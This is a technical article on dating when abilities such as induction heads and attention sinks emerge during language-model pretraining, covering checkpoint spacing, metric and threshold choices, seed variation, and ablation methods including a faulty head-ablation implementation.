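# Detecting when capabilities emerge during pretraining with cheap online probes

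## What emerges during pretraining, and how it can be observed

Pretraining is the long first stage of making a large language model. Developers run a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. At each training step, the network predicts every next token in a batch of text, a formula scores the errors as a number called the loss, and an optimiser shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 nats on that token.

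Average loss falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and its curve looks smooth on most plots, but some abilities appear within a short stretch of training. Researchers can study that stretch afterwards if they have checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Each checkpoint is a complete model, so they can run it and examine its internals to learn when an ability appeared, which parts of the network produce it, and whether anyone could have predicted it. An ability's onset is the first point in training at which the model passes a stated test and continues to pass it. An online probe is a measurement of the model's behaviour or internals that takes little compute and is made while the model trains.

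The term "emergence" causes some confusion because much of the literature also uses it for abilities that only the larger models have when finished models of different sizes are compared. Here it refers to abilities that appear in a single model during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) treats training and scaling as two separate axes, and one of its results shows why the distinction is useful. Models' accuracy on a task correlated with how often the task's terms occur in the training data, but only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters (weights). Someone who compared only the finished models would have seen that the correlation depends on size, but not when in training it appeared.

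### Heads, the residual stream and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. For every token in its input a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out representing that token alone. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

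$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what each layer's two kinds of component have added. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out and see how the model does without it.

The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. Attention heads, several of which run in parallel in every layer, move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one. The softmax function turns these comparisons into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds up the values, a third set of vectors, in proportion to those weights and writes the result into the residual stream. Separate weights determine where a head reads and what it copies from there. A circuit is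 a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it more formally as a subgraph of the model's computational graph.

### Induction, worked by hand

In the text A B C D A, where the letters stand for arbitrary tokens, B followed the first A, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. To make that guess, an attention head at position 5 (the second A) has to copy from position 2 (the B). In the first layer, however, the key at position 2 is computed from the token B alone, so it contains no information about the A before it. A first-layer head whose query matches A can find position 1 (the first A), but copying from there gives A instead of B.

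Two heads in different layers solve the problem together. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2 it reads A and adds the equivalent of "the token before this one was A" to the residual stream at that position. In the later layer, the key at position 2 therefore carries that information. The query at position 5 matches this key, so the later head, called the induction head, attends to position 2 and copies B, which raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the previous-token head shifting the key by one token. They mention another algorithm, available to models that keep position information in the residual stream, but the shifted key is the standard account. An induction head of this kind has nothing to match until some head supplies the previous token. That makes the previous-token head an obvious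 candidate for a precursor, an internal change that regularly comes before a capability.

A model with a single attention layer cannot build this circuit. Instead, it uses fixed statistics from its training data, such as "if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, then C is likely". Induction doesn't need these statistics, so it works even on tokens that have never appeared together before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and raises that token's score in the output.

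Often the current token has no earlier occurrence, but softmax still forces the head's attention weights to sum to one. Elhage and colleagues observed that their induction heads then attend to the first token, where the value vector is small, and so add almost nothing. Many other heads do the same. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token regardless of content is called an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) credits the softmax explanation to Xiao and colleagues and adds a structural one, that the first token is a stable anchor because every later position can attend to it and it receives nothing from other tokens.

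It is less clear whether sinks are idle. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes both the reading of the sink as an implicit "no-op" and newer work which holds that it carries global information. Sinks are also hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that several heads kept using the first token even after the model was given a purpose-built, learnable sink, which was left out of the final design. Sinks are so common that anyone who reads attention patterns has to account for them. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint on three models with about a billion parameters each (active parameters, for one of them), classified between 52% and 81% of all heads as sinks at the end of training, with none in the first two layers.

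### The phase change of 2022

This line of work began when Olsson and colleagues followed transformers of many sizes through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap jumped to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. Its final value was much the same in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump, the only place in training where it steepened instead of flattening out.

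The changes in individual predictions fit the mechanism. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better during this window at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" in the text was followed by "Dursley".

Coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, and Olsson and colleagues had two better kinds. One was an experiment on the architecture. They let each head blend the key of the current token with the key of the token before it,

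$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$ for each head. This hands the model the shifted key for free. One-layer models, which otherwise show no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning, now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The other kind was ablation, the removal of heads from a trained model. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning vanished with the induction heads.

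The evidence for large models is weaker, as the paper acknowledges. It had only 15 points in time for those runs and no ablations of the full-scale models, and it could not rule out a common cause, such as the network first learning to combine layers at that moment. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later reproduced the sharp transition under more controlled conditions, using a small transformer on a synthetic task. Accuracy stayed at 50%, then rose suddenly to 99.99% as the induction circuit formed.

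Induction circuits and attention sinks can emerge at different points in pretraining. In OLMo 1B, one of the three models in Xu's study, the induction circuit had formed by 23 billion tokens, but the share of heads acting as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% only between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu finds a similar gap in OLMoE, although the sinks in that model formed gradually. These are single training runs, and nobody has yet replicated the result, but a gap of ten times or more in tokens is hard to attribute to noise.

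### Why induction became the test case

Induction is a good first test for a new online probe, and a probe that cannot find induction heads is probably not worth trying on anything harder. Test data is easy to generate, since any random sequence will do and the right answer is known. Researchers understand the mechanism well enough to predict which heads should matter. Induction also emerges abruptly and early in training in many models, so studying it takes only modest compute.

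The same properties make induction unrepresentative. It depends on a few attention heads, whereas factual recall seems to rely heavily on MLPs. It can be seen in the prediction of a single token, and Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain single-token predictions and struggle with behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Induction is also so widespread in ordinary text that it visibly affects the average loss, whereas Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on the same curve. Induction is therefore an easy test for a probe, and it remains open how well a probe that works for induction would work for an ability that grows slowly or has no known circuit.

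### The public checkpoints

Few people can afford to pretrain a model just to study how it learns, so most of this research uses checkpoints that others have published. Later releases followed the example of Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. It has 16 models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each. In the comparison by Biderman and colleagues, the earlier suite with the most checkpoints had 30. Each Pythia training step processes 2,097,152 tokens, and a full run processes about 300 billion. The checkpoints cover the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every thousandth step.

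The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) followed with OLMo. The first paper, *OLMo* (2024), announced more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. OLMoE is a related mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (about 1 billion of 7 billion) for each token. The three records begin differently, as Xu's list of published checkpoints shows.

| Model | First checkpoint after training starts | Share of the run | Length of the run |
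|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | step 1, about 2 million tokens | 0.0007% | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | step 1,000, about 2 billion tokens | 0.07% | 3 trillion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | step 5,000, about 20 billion tokens | 0.4% | 5.1 trillion tokens |

Olsson and colleagues found that induction forms between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If it forms in the same window in these models, their checkpoints capture little of it. Xu finds induction in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens, but that is the earliest checkpoint, so induction could have formed at any point before then. Pythia's finely spaced checkpoints end at step 512, about 1.1 billion tokens, and only one of the evenly spaced checkpoints after that, at 4.2 billion tokens, falls inside the window.

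Ai2 has since retrained the start of one run from the original initial weights, after the official model was finished, and it warns that the two runs are not identical. The resulting set, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, has a checkpoint at every thousandth step from step 0. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which uses the set, counts 37 checkpoints, up to about 76 billion tokens. Sampling checkpoints sparsely can also lose resolution. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers nine models from four families at roughly one checkpoint per 20 billion tokens, which is sensible for abilities that develop over hundreds of billions of tokens but far too coarse for induction.

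### Three ways of looking at a checkpoint

A researcher can test a checkpoint's behaviour by giving it inputs and scoring the outputs. This is the most direct evidence that the model has an ability, but it doesn't show where in the network the ability resides. Researchers can also examine the model's internals. One pass over a set of inputs yields the attention pattern and output of every head, from which they can compute which heads look like induction heads, previous-token heads or sinks. These measurements don't establish that the model depends on those heads. Barez and colleagues make the same point about probing in general, which detects information that is present in a network whether or not the network uses it.

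Ablation answers that question better than any other available method. The researcher removes a component's output or replaces it with something uninformative, then runs the test again and measures how much performance drops. This takes one more run of the test for every component, and the researcher must repeat the whole sweep at each checkpoint because components change their roles. In the 2024 experiment on induction heads, cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered the finished model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, the same heads had contributed to performance on the task, which a sweep of the final model alone would have missed.

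Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations but had none for their largest models. Reading a model's internals takes a small fraction of that effort and covers every head at every checkpoint, but the readings are reliable only to the extent that they identify the same components as ablation would.

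## Defining the onset and dating it from saved checkpoints

To date an onset, a researcher must choose what to ask the model, how to score its answers, what score counts as a pass, how long the model must keep passing, and which checkpoints to examine. These choices can change the date substantially, and some of them determine whether there is a date at all.

### What the model has to do

Language models operate other software by writing a tool call, a short block of structured text that names a program and gives its arguments. Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, compared how well two small Spanish-language security models do this. Their usual benchmark gives credit if the right tool's name appears anywhere in the answer. The model with about 660 million parameters scored 0.660 on it, and the one with 1.1 billion scored 0.650. Santillana then gave both models real examples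 from their training data and counted only well-formed calls. The smaller model wrote one on all six examples and the larger model on none, because the larger model had earned its benchmark score by mentioning tools in prose. In a later phase of the larger model's training, its benchmark score peaked at a checkpoint where it wrote no valid calls.

The stricter test can also date the wrong ability. Santillana ran it on 15 saved checkpoints of the smaller model, from step 1,000 to step 154,000, with five examples that needed a tool call and one whose instructions forbade it. The model wrote a well-formed call on all five at every checkpoint, which would put the onset before the first checkpoint, within roughly the first 65 million tokens. But it also wrote a call on the forbidden example at every checkpoint, and was about as likely to open a call there as on the other five. The early date therefore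 reflects a habit of starting answers with a tool call. There is no sign that the model ever learned to decide when a call is appropriate, so this run gives no onset date for that ability.

One forbidden example is weak evidence, but a larger set of prompts supports it. When a prompt needed no call but mentioned a shell command or the identifier of a known security flaw, the last saved checkpoint avoided making a call in only 9% of cases. The study is a single-author preprint on one pair of models, and the run stopped at 64% of its schedule. Whatever the model, though, a test needs some cases where the correct response omits the behaviour.

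Induction tests can go wrong in a similar way. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), another single-author preprint, describes small transformers trained on an artificial language in which sequences repeat. In the first design, every repeat came at the same distance, so a model could copy the token, say, 20 places back instead of finding the earlier match. This shortcut needs no induction head. Howe found it in a trial run and varied the distances.

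### Accuracy, log-probability and apparent jumps

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it doesn't measure progress that falls short of a right answer. The log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer does, because it rises as soon as that answer becomes more likely.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many abilities only appear to emerge suddenly because a nonlinear or discontinuous metric turns smooth improvement into a jump. The paper is about sudden gains with model size, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. If an answer has five tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gives each correct token probability $p$, the probability of a fully correct answer is $p^5$.

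| $p$ per token | Probability that all five are right | Log-probability of the answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | −3.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | −1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | −0.5 |

Someone who watches only the middle column sees an ability take off between 0.7 and 0.9, although nothing special happened to the model there.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, reply that abilities also arise sharply when they measure the probability of a single correct token, which is continuous. That answers the part of the objection about all-or-nothing scoring of long answers, but it doesn't fully answer the rest. Probability grows exponentially with log-probability, so a steady rise in log-probability can look like a sudden breakthrough when probability is plotted. If the log-probability climbed by one nat per checkpoint from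 −9 to 0, the probability would stay below 0.02 for the first six checkpoints and then go from 0.14 to 1 over the last two intervals.

Better evidence comes from jumps that remain abrupt on a logarithmic scale. Howe measured how much the Pythia models gain, in nats, from having seen a random sequence before. The gain was 0.022 at 1.07 billion tokens and 9.7 at the next checkpoint examined, at about 2.1 billion. That increase looks abrupt in both accuracy and log-probability, although it could have been gradual between the two checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps in an artificial task where each output bit depends on a few input bits that the model has to locate. The loss at each output position, which is a log-probability, stayed flat and then fell abruptly, at different times for different positions.

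The choice of metric can create a jump, though some jumps appear under any metric. A jump in accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, so it makes sense to record both scores at every checkpoint, as Billa (2026) did for a set of small algorithmic tasks in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*.

A continuous score can also mislead if researchers measure it at the wrong token position. In Santillana's smaller model, the probability of a tool call at the first position of the answer never rose above two in a million, because the model had learned to write a line break first. At the second position, the probability was 0.86 at step 1,000 and above 0.999 from step 30,000 on. Anyone who logged only the first position would have concluded that the ability never emerged, even though the model was writing tool calls on every example.

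### Where to put the threshold

One rule places the onset at the point where a score first reaches half of its maximum in that run. The rule adapts to each model and needs no prior knowledge of what a good score is, but a late outlier can make it fail. This happened in one run of Howe's Pythia analysis, for which Howe had adopted the rule in advance, and it had already happened in Howe's earlier experiments on other networks.

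A single stray checkpoint can shift the onset if it is defined as the first point where the score reaches half its maximum. Suppose a score settles at 4 after the transition, but one checkpoint near the end reads 10. Half of the maximum is then 5, which the settled score never reaches, so the onset moves to the stray checkpoint. The rule also can't be used during a run, because the maximum isn't known until training ends. Howe replaced it with an absolute criterion, a gain of at least 2 nats on repeated sequences. In the models trained for the study, the gain had to hold for two evaluations in a row.

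The right level for an absolute threshold depends on what a model can score without the ability. Billa trained five transformers, with 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on eight tasks at three difficulty levels each. Billa dated each onset to the first step where accuracy exceeded 0.1 for at least five consecutive checkpoints, which gave 120 dates between step 100 and step 56,000. Billa justifies the low threshold by noting that a random guess over the whole vocabulary would be right less than 1% of the time.

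That baseline is wrong for some of the tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of bits and answers ODD or EVEN. Once it has learned to write one of those words, it will be right about half the time without counting anything. In the easiest modular arithmetic task, which asks for the remainder after division by 2, 3, 5 or 7, a model that always gives the same small number would score nearly 30%. Billa dates that task to step 200 in all five models, but dates the next difficulty level to between step 2,500 and step 8,000. The early date may well mark when the models learned the answer format. The parity results are consistent with this, since the models pass within 800 steps in 14 of 15 cases. In the remaining case, which is hard to explain on any interpretation, the smallest model doesn't pass eight-bit parity until step 19,000.

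For the harder tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, the threshold seems to matter less. Billa reports that raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 moves those dates by less than 15%, though the paper's tables give only the dates for 0.1. For a multiplication date of 44,500 steps, a 15% shift would be more than 6,000 steps.

Dating an onset by a threshold is especially unreliable when the score rises past it slowly. In Xu's study of attention sinks, 69.9% of OLMoE's 256 heads qualified as sinks at 838 billion tokens and 71.5% at 1,677 billion. The 70% milestone therefore falls at 1,677 billion tokens, although one more sink at the earlier checkpoint would have moved it to 838 billion.

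### How long a pass must last

Requiring several passes in a row keeps a lucky checkpoint from counting as an onset. Xu dates the first sink in OLMo 1B to 10 billion tokens, but reports in the same paper that the share of sinks is zero at both 23 and 52 billion. Either the first sink was a passing fluctuation or one of the figures is wrong. Requiring two consecutive passes would have excluded that sink and dated the first lasting sinks to 117 billion tokens.

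If checkpoints are unevenly spaced, an onset rule stated in checkpoints covers different amounts of training at different points in the run. Billa saved the weights every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. Five consecutive checkpoints therefore span 400 steps early in the run, 2,000 in the middle and 8,000 late. An ability that appeared for 3,000 steps and then disappeared would count as an onset at step 5,000 and as noise at step 60,000. With about ten checkpoints per model, as in Xu's record, five in a row would cover half of the data. It would be better to state the rule in steps or tokens and then check how many checkpoints that covers.

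The persistence requirement also delays confirmation, because the onset is the first of the five passes but can't be confirmed until the fifth. This doesn't matter when studying finished runs, but it leaves less time to react when monitoring a live run.

### Searching instead of scanning

Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model, so scanning all of them takes many evaluations when there are many models. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search instead. They first tested the final checkpoint. If the model passed, they tested one in the middle, where a pass meant that the onset came in the first half and a failure meant the second. Each further test halved the remaining range. Because 154 is less than $2^8 = 256$, at most eight tests after the first find the earliest passing checkpoint. For 50 training runs, that is at most 450 evaluations per task, compared with 7,700 for a full scan.

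The method works only if a model that has gained an ability keeps it. Baherwani and colleagues state this assumption and report that it held in their data, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Howe scores induction by the strongest match between any head's attention and the induction pattern. In Pythia-70m, this score reached 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Someone who started a search from that later checkpoint with a threshold of 0.5 would conclude that induction had never formed. At its earliest saved checkpoint, Santillana's larger model wrote well-formed calls on three of five examples, all copied exactly from training data. It wrote none 2,000 steps later and didn't recover during the rest of the pretraining that Santillana examined.

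An attention score can fall while the model's output stays correct, so the Pythia-70m result doesn't refute the assumption made by Baherwani and colleagues, who tested outputs. But their definition requires a pass at the final checkpoint, so a run that gained an ability and lost it again would be grouped with runs that never had it. Testing a dozen checkpoints spread over the run before starting the search would catch a long-lasting loss like the one in Pythia-70m, and the total number of checkpoints tested would still be far below 154.

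### The same model with ten different seeds

Besides saving computation, Baherwani and colleagues aimed to separate what is typical of a model size from what happened in one run. They used EleutherAI's published repeat training runs of the smaller Pythia models, each of which starts from different random weights set by a number called the seed. The study covers ten runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters).

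The main test is copying. The prompt contains a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model has to supply. The ability has emerged if the correct token is the model's most likely next token. Three further tasks are completing a word that occurred earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model reads a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something to someone, and has to name Mary as the recipient.

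All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned the copying example. At the smaller sizes, some runs never did, although they had the same architecture and amount of training as others that succeeded. The runs that learned it did so at points scattered through training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Indirect object identification was harder, and most runs hadn't learned it even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Even small models learned to complete a repeated word early in training.

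Variation between seeds makes single-run dates harder to interpret. With one run per size, a lucky small model can beat an unlucky larger one, and an ability that half the runs acquire will look either possible or impossible at that size. The scatter probably depends on the ability and the setup. Mainly to forecast the date for each seed, Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a ratio of 1.3. Pythia's checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 are too far apart to show a spread that small, which may be why all five public Pythia models in Howe's analysis seem to acquire induction at the same time.

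Baherwani and colleagues date each onset on one prompt, because different prompts for the same task gave different dates. This keeps the dates precise, but each applies only to its prompt, not to the task in general. Ten of the 410-million-parameter runs passed the main copying test. The paper's check with several copying prompts includes only the runs that solved every prompt, and it lists seven, so the other three failed at least one.

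#### Transplanting attention patterns

To find out what changes at the onset, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passes with the one just before it. An attention head's output is $SV$, where $S$ holds its attention weights and $V$ the values it copies. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint, recorded one head's attention weights $S'$, and substituted them for $S$ in the earlier checkpoint. The head then computed $S'V$ with its old values, and they changed nothing else in the earlier model. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the swap raised the probability of the correct answer.

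Many of the top heads were becoming attention sinks, so the researchers discarded any head whose attention to the first token had increased from every position and kept the 16 highest-ranked of the rest. Transplanting the patterns of these heads together recovered most of the gap between the two checkpoints, and adding more heads recovered more. In the copying task, two of the heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to recognisable patterns. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. In indirect object identification, one head at first divided its attention between the names, then shifted most of it to Mary.

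The experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint could already turn the right attention pattern into the right answer but did not yet produce that pattern itself. Baherwani and colleagues call attention the bottleneck, and for these tasks the evidence is good, but two features of the design make the result look stronger than it is. First, they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to measure recovery. Second, the transplanted pattern comes from a model that has already solved the prompt, so it points to where the answer is, and the earlier checkpoint only has to read the answer from that position.

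Somewhat reassuringly, some of the same heads recur across different copying prompts. In the seven large runs, shared heads made up an average of 23% of all selected heads, compared with about 5% for random choices. In the weakest run they made up 7%, barely above chance.

Artificial tasks allowed a cleaner test, since the right attention pattern is known in advance. In one task, the model had to apply a simple rule to neighbouring cells in a row of 512. Without help, it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention toward the right cells throughout training, the initial plateau shrank to about 100 steps, and it was equally short for other row lengths. Longer inputs made the pattern harder to find even though the rule stayed the same. Extra attention heads helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern,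 so a model with more heads is more likely to learn it. This would explain why onset varies between seeds and comes earlier in larger models, but it remains a hypothesis. The language models in the study all have fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities tested are elementary.

### A date is an interval

Saved checkpoints can only place an onset within an interval, after the last checkpoint that fails and no later than the first that passes. Baherwani and colleagues report the midpoint of this interval, which is reasonable where Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, since the error is at most 500 steps. When checkpoints are further apart, a midpoint suggests more precision than they can support.

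Xu compares induction with attention sinks, counting a head as an induction head if it attends to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to a baseline. The table gives an interval for each milestone, in billions of tokens, calculated from the checkpoints Xu lists.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 1.1–6.3 | 10–23 | by 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 1.1–6.3 | 117–264 | 20–41 |
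| 30% | 21–80 | 117–264 | 41–104 |
| 50% | 80–300 | 117–264 | 104–419 |
| 70% | not reached | 117–264 | 838–1,677 |

In OLMo 1B, the intervals don't overlap, so induction came well before sinks became the majority. Xu puts the ratio between the two onsets at 11.5 (264/23), but given the intervals it could be anywhere from about 5 (117/23) to about 26 (264/10). In OLMoE, induction heads also appeared before sinks became the majority, by a factor of at least 5.

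OLMo's checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the share jumped within a billion tokens or climbed steadily across a whole interval, as Xu partly acknowledges in the paper's limitations. All four sink milestones fall into the interval from 117 to 264 billion tokens, when the share rose from 7% to 70%. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts it with a gradual ramp in OLMoE. The change may have been abrupt, but the interval is about half as long as Pythia's entire training run, and the share rose by an average of only 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. The rise in OLMoE was slightly faster, at 0.46 points per billion, from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42.2% at 104 billion. OLMo's change looks sharper on a logarithmic axis because it happened at higher token counts, where the axis is more compressed.

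More checkpoints may already exist between the two on either side of the jump. Xu describes these two as adjacent published checkpoints, but they are 70,000 steps apart, and Ai2 announced a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the original OLMo models. If this release follows the same practice, there are 69 checkpoints between them.

In Pythia 1B, three induction heads and the 10% mark for sinks both first appear at 6.3 billion tokens, and neither was present at 1.1 billion. Their order is unresolved, and the shared date isn't evidence of a single transition. In a separate calibration by Xu at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, one head already scores 125 times the baseline for induction. If fewer than 10% of the heads were sinks at that point, the first induction head came before the 10% mark. The checkpoint is public, so one more run of the same screen would give the sink count.

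## Repeated ablation as the reference test, and what it costs

When researchers ablate a component, they have to replace its output with something, because later layers still take the residual stream as input. The three common replacements are zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over many inputs (mean ablation), and its output on a second prompt with a different right answer (activation patching). For induction, the first prompt might contain A B and end in A, while the second contains A C and ends in A.

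The choice of ablation affects the result. Suppose that, along one direction of the residual stream, a head writes 6 on the prompt under study, 4 on the contrasting prompt and 5 on average. Zero ablation changes the stream by 6, mean ablation by 1 and patching by 2. Most of the 6 is a constant that the head writes whatever the text. Later layers may rely on that constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the information the head carries. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) also raises this problem, noting that zero ablation creates activations that never occurred during training.

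Mean ablation keeps the constant, although the average may not be a value that any real input produces. Patching uses only values that the model computes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's effect as the change in the score when the component's value on the contrasting prompt replaces its value on the original one. This measures only what differs between the two prompts, so a necessary head whose value is the same on both has an effect of zero. The sweeps described below use zero ablation, which needs neither averages nor a second prompt.

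### From the baseline to the controls

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper to the study of attention sinks, describes an ablation procedure with two controls. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random pair A B, some filler and then A again, and the score is the share of sequences for which the model's top prediction is B. Xu tested six heads in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, having selected them using a signal that takes little compute to measure.

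| What Xu removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 16.1% |
| All six chosen heads | 0.85% |
| Random heads, the same number from each of the same layers | 10.6% |
| Every head in those layers | 0% |

Xu also removed the six heads one at a time. Removing any one of the three induction heads lowered performance by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of the three previous-token heads lowered it by at most about one point.

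The random group shows how much damage comes from removing any heads at all from those layers. Removing the random group caused a drop of 5.5 points, and removing the chosen six caused a drop of 15.3, just under three times as much, although Xu's text has about four. Removing every head in those layers gives the upper bound on the damage, and removing the chosen six came close to it with a sixth of the heads.

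Ablating a single random group of heads is not enough of a control. Pythia 1B's baseline accuracy was 4.05%, and Xu's first random control for a larger set of heads raised it to 36.05%. Eight further draws averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Depending on the draw, removing random heads looked almost as destructive as removing the circuit or raised accuracy several times over. Xu tried three follow-up ablations to find the cause of the jump, but none reproduced it.

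The main results for the three larger models also rest on one random draw each.

| Model | Induction heads removed | Baseline | After removal | Random heads removed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The result is clearest in Pythia. In OLMoE, ablating the random heads also removed most of the ability, so the evidence that these four heads are special is much weaker. Xu suggests that the layers in question contain many other heads related to induction.

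### What a drop in the score establishes

If removing a group lowers test performance far more than removing matched random groups does, the ability depends on that group, and researchers call the group necessary. This conclusion applies only to the checkpoint tested, the test used and the way the group's output was replaced.

A head can be necessary for an ability without doing the computation itself. Xu also removed the eight strongest previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, none of which belonged to the induction group, and accuracy fell to zero. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, so removing either group destroys the ability. Because two groups that work in sequence can each account for the whole ability, the effects of separate ablations don't add up to 100%.

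To test whether the group is sufficient, the researcher does the reverse, keeping the group and replacing everything else with outputs from a contrasting prompt. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. To find out whether the group serves only this ability, the researcher also has to test other abilities.

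A single-head ablation that shows no effect is even weaker evidence. If either of two heads can perform the task, removing one changes nothing, and a sweep of single heads misses both. In a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained, removing any one of four heads left accuracy at 59% or higher, but removing all four cut it from 84% to 15%. Larger models can spread induction across more heads. In Pythia 410M, accuracy started at 3.7%, was still 0.85% after Xu removed three heads, and reached zero only when Xu removed all 11 heads that passed the attention screen. To find redundant heads without such a screen, a researcher has to remove heads in combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

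### An audit of GPT-2 small

All of this assumes that the code removes the head it is supposed to remove. Huang found an existing implementation that did not. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and each head $h$ produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. The attention block joins the 12 vectors into one of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection:

$$\text{output} = [z_1, \dots, z_{12}]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_h W_O^{(h)}$$

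where $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the matrix that multiplies head $h$. To remove the third head, the code must set $z_3$ to zero *before* the multiplication. The faulty code instead took the finished output and set its third block of 64 numbers to zero. Each of those numbers is already a sum over all 12 heads, so this removes a little of every head and leaves most of the third head's contribution in place.

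Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the prompt lists four common words and repeats the first three, and the model has to supply the fourth. The effects of the 144 heads under the faulty version were almost uncorrelated with those under the correct one ($r = 0.057$), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 ($r = 0.001$, again with no overlap).

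This is a single-author preprint on two closely related models, but the error follows from the algebra, so it can occur in any transformer whose heads share an output projection. The error is easy to make because the attention module's output is the natural place to intervene. It is also easy to catch with an automatic test like the one in Huang's code, which checks that the ablation zeroes the requested part of the projection's input and leaves the rest unchanged. Xu's ablations also act on that input, so they avoid the problem.

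#### Floors, ceilings and held-out data

Accuracy can fail to show the damage an ablation does. GPT-2 small got 0% on Huang's addition problems, so no ablation could reduce its accuracy. It got 99.5% on the copying task, where the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, a probability of about 0.44. An ablation could lower that probability considerably without changing accuracy, as long as the right word remained the model's top prediction. Huang therefore ranked the heads by log-probability, which can show damage on both tasks.

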